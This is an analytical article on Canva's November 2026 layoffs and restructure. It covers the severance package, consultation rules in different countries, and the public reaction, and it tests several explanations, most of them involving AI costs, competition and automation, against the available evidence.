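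Those shares are hard to sell, though. Former employees may have to wait for the company to arrange a sale or list on the stock market. Canva had also lowered its internal valuation in August. The change was valuable, but departing employees could not count on it to cover their living costs.

According to Greenwood, the package also included 12 months of continued healthcare cover and a year's access to Canva Care, a support service for employees and their families. Human Resources Director, citing The Sydney Morning Herald, adds that the healthcare applied only where Canva already provided it. The cover would matter most in the United States, where many people get health insurance through their job and can lose it when they leave. In Australia, the public system covers residents whether or not they work.

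Departing staff could keep their company MacBooks and would get individual career coaching, practice interviews and a year of LinkedIn Premium. Canva assigned some of its recruiters to review their résumés. They may have had time for this because Canva expected to hire fewer people. The company also planned an opt-in directory of former staff to share with investors, partners and other contacts.

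The most unusual part of the offer was the Canva Collective Fund. Departing staff could apply for a US$10,000 grant to start a business or run a project that helps their local community, and Canva would take no share of what they created. The grant was small next to the rest of the package, equal to one month's pay for someone on US$120,000 a year, and it was not guaranteed. The fund was also cheap for Canva, since even 300 grants would cost US$3 million, about the same as six months' salary for 50 people on that pay.

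### Different timetables in different countries

Stan reported that, according to the note, the timing of talks with affected staff would depend on local rules. The timing matters because some places require a company to talk to staff before it decides, while others let it decide first.

In Australia, the industry-wide rules that cover many office and technical workers require an employer to discuss a major change with staff once it has made a definite decision. An employer that plans to dismiss 15 or more people must also notify a government agency and give any union it knows has members among them a chance to discuss how to avoid the dismissals or soften their effects. These steps can take days or weeks, but there is no long minimum wait.

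British law requires employers to consult while redundancies are still a proposal. If an employer proposes to make at least 20 people redundant at one workplace within 90 days, it must start consulting at least 30 days before the first dismissal takes effect, or at least 45 days before if it proposes 100 or more. Counted from 4 November, those periods would end on 4 December and 19 December. A British employee whose job was at risk could therefore still be working at Canva long after a colleague in Sydney had left.

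American federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but only if enough people at a single site lose their jobs. A company with American staff in several cities could cut many jobs across the country without reaching the threshold at any one office. Some states have stricter rules.

These differences give Canva another reason not to publish a split on the first day. Announcing an exact number of dismissals in a country where it still had to consult would have suggested that the consultation could not change anything. Canva could still have given a partial count for the places where it had already made its decisions.

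### The first days and the reaction

Canva sent affected staff a calendar invitation to an optional one-on-one meeting with a senior leader from their own area. Those leaving kept access to work email and Slack messages until the end of that week, which would have given them two or three days to collect contacts and say goodbye to colleagues, including those overseas.

Canva scheduled an all-staff meeting for Tuesday, 10 November, to explain the changes and answer questions. By then, staff who had left under this timetable would have lost their accounts, so the meeting was mainly for those who remained or were still in consultation. They had reason to ask how many colleagues had gone, which teams would move to Sydney and whether the company planned more cuts.

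Much of the early public reaction was about how well Canva was treating departing staff. Hinchliffe found people across LinkedIn praising Perkins for her candour and the help on offer. Greenwood quoted Jasveer Singh, chief executive of the matchmaking company KnotDating, who called the announcement a "master-class" in handling layoffs, and Mark Di Stefano of the Australian Financial Review, who thought the package "exceedingly generous".

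The package largely deserved its praise, especially as it applied to people who had recently joined. Perkins's note was praised too highly for candour, because she did not tell her staff or anyone else how many people were losing their jobs. She did admit that the company had become too complicated and apologised for the harm to those affected, which many chief executives avoid doing.

Greenwood also quoted a sceptic on social media who suspected that the US$10,000 grants came with fine print allowing Canva to claim something back from a successful business. There was little basis for this, since Canva had said it would take no ownership. The same person had a stronger objection, that the package gave people no real security. Six months' pay gives much more security to an engineer who finds work in three months than to a specialist whose kind of job other software companies are also cutting.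 Atlassian's cuts in March had already put experienced people on the Australian job market, and Human Resources Director reports that WiseTech Global, another Sydney software company, had announced 2,000 job cuts earlier in the year.

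## Explanations for the cuts, tested against the evidence

Perkins told staff that growth had slowed and the company had become too complicated. Journalists offered further reasons, all involving AI. The table lists five explanations and the evidence we should see if each is true.

| Explanation | Who offers it | What we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Growth slowed and the organisation became unwieldy | Perkins | Staff numbers rising faster than revenue; cuts aimed at managers and overlapping jobs |
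| AI costs too much to run | The Information, Hinchliffe | Savings big enough, and soon enough, to help with the AI bill |
| Customers are turning to other AI tools | Hinchliffe, The Information, Bloomberg | Less use of Canva after April 2026, starting with casual users |
| AI lets fewer people do the same work | Bloomberg, Information Age | Cuts in work that AI already does at Canva |
| Canva is moving money or posts into in-house models | The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) comes closest, according to Xinhua | More research hiring, spared AI teams, a spending figure or a founder saying so |

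Several of these can be true together. If customers left for ChatGPT, for example, that would be one reason why growth slowed.

### Slower growth and too many handovers

Of the two explanations Perkins gave, slower growth is a reason to employ fewer people, while poor coordination would have been a reason to reorganise even if sales were booming. *Canva restructure hits 1,271 roles as growth slows* (Ingham, 2026) quotes a complaint in the note that improving one part of the product often took "more handovers and coordination than necessary".

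The evidence fits this account well. Canva's staff grew by 9%, from about 5,300 in May to about 5,780 in November, while its annualised revenue was reportedly flat. Obrecht had talked of headcount growing by 5% in a whole year. The two staff counts may not cover the same people, but if Canva's workforce did outgrow its sales, that is an ordinary reason to cut jobs. Merging three organisations and removing layers of management are also sensible remedies for too many handovers.

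But handovers can't explain why other technology companies were cutting jobs in the same year. Ingham mentions reports that Meta planned to cut about 8,000 jobs and notes that Oracle ended its financial year with about 21,000 fewer staff. Some shared pressure probably affected the timing of the cuts. It may not have been AI, since many technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, when Canva's workforce quadrupled.

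More importantly, Perkins's account does not explain why growth slowed. Slower growth could be the true reason for the job cuts and still have been caused by the AI bill, competition from chatbots, or both.

### The AI bill as a reason to cut payroll

The Information headlined its November briefing *Canva Lays Off Workers After AI Rollout Problems*, which gives the order of events but not the cause. Hinchliffe goes further and describes the cost of AI features as half of a "double-whammy" that hit the company.

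The simplest version of this explanation is that Canva cut jobs to pay for computing. Assuming each employee costs Canva US$150,000 a year, cutting half of the 1,271 affected staff would save about US$95 million a year, nearly a quarter of the roughly US$400 million Canva was spending on AI infrastructure and outside models. Cutting only a tenth would save US$19 million, or less than 5%. The cuts could therefore make a real difference to the bill, but Canva has not published how many of the affected staff will lose their jobs.

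The timing fits less well with an urgent need to cut computing costs. Canva is giving departing staff at least six months' pay and will have to support those who relocate, so it will save little before about May 2027. Lowering its AI credit limits could reduce its computing bill the same day.

Canva's own answer to the cost problem was to make its AI cheaper to run, not to cut payroll. Perkins told Osmonbekov in August that Canva had slowed the rollout while it "rebuilt the architecture, reduced unit costs and strengthened the business model". By then it had cut the cost of each AI task by nearly 90%. "Strengthened the business model" is vague enough to include job cuts, but Perkins was explaining why Canva had held back a product.

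A planned stock market listing makes the explanation somewhat more plausible. Investors deciding whether to buy shares in 2027 would care about Canva's future costs, so savings that start in May 2027 could still help. That gives Canva a motive, but it is not evidence that Perkins acted on it.

The AI bill more probably contributed to the cuts indirectly, by slowing growth, which Perkins gave as a reason for the restructure. *Figma, Canva Showing Growing Pains of AI Pivot* explains that the bill led Canva to hold back a rollout that should have brought in paying subscribers. But growth seems to have stalled too early in the year for the held-back rollout to explain all of the slowdown.

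### Customers who can manage without Canva

Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times argues that AI lets people do more on their own without specialist programs. The most specific evidence that this has hurt Canva is still The Information's report, based on one unnamed source, that users turned to ChatGPT after OpenAI released its new image model in April.

Canva can point to its popularity in reply. Andreessen Horowitz ranked it third among AI products on the web and fourth among AI mobile apps, according to Fortune (2026). But the ranking dates from March, before OpenAI released that model. A company can also keep third place while losing users if the fourth-place product is far enough behind.

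Perkins also said that people using Canva AI 2.0 were making three times as many designs as users of the previous version. That doesn't rule out a loss of customers either. Suppose a million keen users go from 10 designs a month to 30, while two million casual users who each made two a month leave for ChatGPT. Canva would then have two million fewer users, but they would make 16 million more designs a month in total. A better test would be to compare the number of monthly users at the end of 2026 with the 265 million of a year earlier, counting free and paying users separately.

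Most casual users pay nothing, so Canva would have lost little revenue by November even if many of them had left. Their departure could still have convinced Perkins that the product had to change quickly. Creative Bloq's *Canva's mass layoffs are a warning sign for creative tech* quotes her telling staff that "success in our first chapter doesn't guarantee success in the next". That sounds more like worry about losing customers than satisfaction with the work software was saving.

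Competition is a plausible reason for the restructure, and Perkins's own words suggest it. But the evidence on how many users Canva lost is weak. It comes from one unnamed person, so we cannot tell whether the loss was thousands or tens of millions.

### Fewer people for the same work

Bloomberg also wrote that software companies are using AI to operate with fewer workers, but it gave no example from Canva. Information Age "understands" that the rise of free AI tools is changing the skills Canva needs and the way it structures its teams. Journalists often use "understands" for information from someone they cannot name. Even if the claim is correct, Canva could need different skills without needing fewer people.

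Canva's leaders clearly wanted more output from each employee. The company grades engineers on their use of AI, and in 2025 it gave most of its technical writers' work to engineers with "new tools". The plan to have fewer narrow specialists is consistent with that aim. With AI, a designer can write a passable first version of some code and an engineer can draft a help page, so a small team can manage with fewer specialists.

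Adams's figures from mid-2026 allow a rough estimate of the savings. Staff had made 400 to 500 AI projects in a week, almost half of which were in regular use, and one had saved the legal team 1,500 hours. If 225 tools each saved that much in a year, the total would be about 340,000 hours, or about 190 full-time jobs (3% of the workforce). The estimate is probably too high for those projects, since Adams presumably chose a good example, but it leaves out the coding assistants that engineers use every day, which may save far more.

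Spread over the whole company, the 340,000 hours saved come to little more than an hour a week per person. Saving that much of each person's time doesn't eliminate any one job, so to cut jobs Canva would have to combine roles and redraw teams, which is what the restructure does. The absence of any obvious group of replaced workers is therefore only weak evidence against this explanation.

Other parts of the restructure, such as moving people to Sydney and asking them to come to the office, would achieve little if Canva mainly wanted software to do the work. Canva's workforce also seems to have grown between May and November, while its use of AI was rising.

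A list of the jobs Canva cut would be the most useful evidence for testing these explanations. Cuts mainly in customer support, writing and software testing would suggest that AI was the cause, while cuts mainly to managers and duplicate roles would support Perkins's account. Ingham found no breakdown by function in the note.

Canva had denied some versions of this explanation before November. After Obrecht's Slack message about Anthropic's speed and small staff, a spokesperson told Capital Brief that there were no plans for layoffs. In May, Canva's chief people officer said that slower hiring had nothing to do with AI displacing people. Neither of these spring statements was about the restructure, so they don't show why Canva cut jobs in the autumn.

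### Moving money into in-house models

Canva released Craft 13 days before it announced the restructure, and had already paid to train Craft by then. Savings from the job cuts could therefore only pay for later models, or for the faster versions of Craft that Canva was still developing.

Owning models does create a need for money. A company that replaces a rented model saves on each request but takes on researchers' pay and the cost of training. The number of requests a year at which it breaks even is

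(research pay + training cost) / (rented cost per request − own cost per request).

If Canva's 120 or so researchers each cost US$300,000 a year and training takes another US$20 million of computing, in-house models would cost US$56 million a year. At a saving of 2 cents a picture, Canva would have to make 2.8 billion pictures a year, or about 230 million a month, to break even. People used its AI tools about 800 million times a month at the end of 2025, though many of those uses did not produce pictures and some already ran on Canva's own models. On these assumptions, owning image models probably saves Canva money, but less than the difference in inference costs alone.

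Canva also has to pay the researchers and train the model before the model saves it any money. Doubling the research group would cost another US$36 million a year, about as much as 240 jobs at US$150,000 each. The restructure could easily free up that much money.

Evidence that Canva used the money this way is harder to find. It was advertising for AI researchers in July, but this shows only that the group was hiring before the restructure. Obrecht said in April that "we have to own our models", but he was talking about computing costs and did not propose paying for them with job cuts. His figure of 10% of revenue combined spending on infrastructure and outside model providers, so it doesn't show what Canva spent on training. The first reports of the restructure do not say whether Canva spared its AI teams.

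The best precedent is Leonardo.Ai. Canva, its parent company, reportedly planned to move some Leonardo.Ai staff into matching AI work at Canva, but denied to Capital Brief that it planned job cuts. But these staff already worked on AI, so the move did not shift money from the rest of the business into research.

Xinhua cites an ABC report that the restructure will set Canva up to build AI-related products. But a company can build such products on rented models, so the main evidence linking the job cuts to spending on in-house models is timing.

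### The words "new technology"

Perkins referred to AI without naming it. She wrote that "new technology" was "transforming what people can create, how they create it", and what they expect from products. Generative AI is the only recent technology that obviously fits that description.

The sentence is about Canva's customers. It gives a reason to change the product but doesn't address whether Canva needs fewer people to build it. Read plainly, it supports the explanation that customers have other options more than it supports the explanation that AI is replacing staff. Ingham reports that Canva had also decided to change the roles and skills it needs, which fits either explanation.

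Canva usually talks openly about AI. It had called Craft a "frontier" model less than two weeks before the letter, and Adams had let an interviewer describe Canva as "an AI company that does design". The letter may have left out AI partly out of tact, since it was addressed to people losing their jobs. Mentioning AI would also have been awkward because Canva had reportedly assured staff that its growing use of AI would not lead to layoffs. And its chief executive, who hopes to list the company, has little reason to tell investors that chatbots are taking its customers.

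### A company that did name AI

Other software companies were more direct about AI's role in their cuts. *Human Resources Director* links WiseTech Global's 2,000 job cuts in 2026 to AI. *Building for the future*, a letter to staff from two founders of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, placed the company's layoffs in the context of "the agentic AI era".

In their letters, the founders of both Cloudflare and Canva took personal responsibility and promised to treat departing staff well. Cloudflare's founders said every employee would get an email within the hour explaining how the change affected them, while Canva invited affected staff to individual meetings. The main difference in how they explained the cuts is that Cloudflare's staff could see that their leaders connected the layoffs with AI, whereas Canva's staff had to work out what "new technology" meant and whether it was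 related to their jobs.

Cloudflare's wording is not necessarily better evidence of why people lost their jobs, because what a company says about AI in a layoff letter depends partly on who will read it. Cloudflare sells services to businesses that build AI software, so it benefits from looking ready for widespread use of AI agents. Investors may also prefer to hear that AI has changed how a company works than that it hired too many people. Canva's incentives were different, since many of its customers are designers. Creative Bloq notes that many creative workers already blame companies like Canva and Adobe for spreading AI tools that threaten their work.

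### Whether Canva belongs in counts of AI layoffs

Company statements matter because some widely quoted statistics depend on them. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The count ends a few days before Canva announced its restructure, so it does not include Canva's cuts.

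An updated count that follows the same rule should also leave out Canva, because Canva did not attribute the job losses to AI. It would omit the ten technical writers who lost their jobs in 2025 for the same reason. If the count did include the restructure, the correct number to add would be unclear, since the 1,271 affected staff include people who keep their jobs. Adding all 1,271 would raise the total by only 0.6%.

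Canva alone makes little difference to the total, but the total could be far too low if many other companies write about AI as Canva did. It could also be too high if companies give AI as the reason for cuts they would have made anyway. Without knowing how common each practice is, we can't tell whether the total is too low or too high.

AI can also lead to job losses at a company that hasn't automated any work. A writer might be laid off because software now writes the manual, but a template designer at Canva might be laid off because customers now make posters in ChatGPT. A count based on what employers say will probably include the writer more often than the designer, since companies are more willing to advertise their own efficiency than a rival's success. If competition was a major reason for Canva's cuts, such a count is likely to miss them.

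### Reactions to Perkins's reasons

Hinchliffe, who profiled Perkins for Fortune in 2022, praised her for explaining where Canva had gone off course and wrote that more companies should be so honest. But Hinchliffe herself blamed the cost of AI features and competition from other AI tools, neither of which Perkins named directly. Perkins deserves credit for admitting that growth had slowed and that the company had become too complicated, but she explained the slowdown less well than Hinchliffe's praise suggests.

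Information Age was more critical and headed its account of her wording "Avoiding the AI elephant in the room". Creative Bloq praised Canva's treatment of departing staff but saw a contradiction in a company suffering from the technology it had helped to spread. It called the AI push at Canva and Adobe a "desperate fight for survival". That seems too strong for Canva, which still expected its revenue to grow 20% in 2026.

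Bloomberg changed its emphasis within a day. Its report in The Straits Times on the morning of 4 November opened with job cuts at a company whose growth had slowed for the first time in a decade. A later version, which the Deccan Chronicle published the same day, opened with AI forcing "a structural reckoning" at Canva. That phrase could mean expensive computing, lost customers or automated jobs, and employees would need to know which one it meant to judge whether their own jobs were safe.
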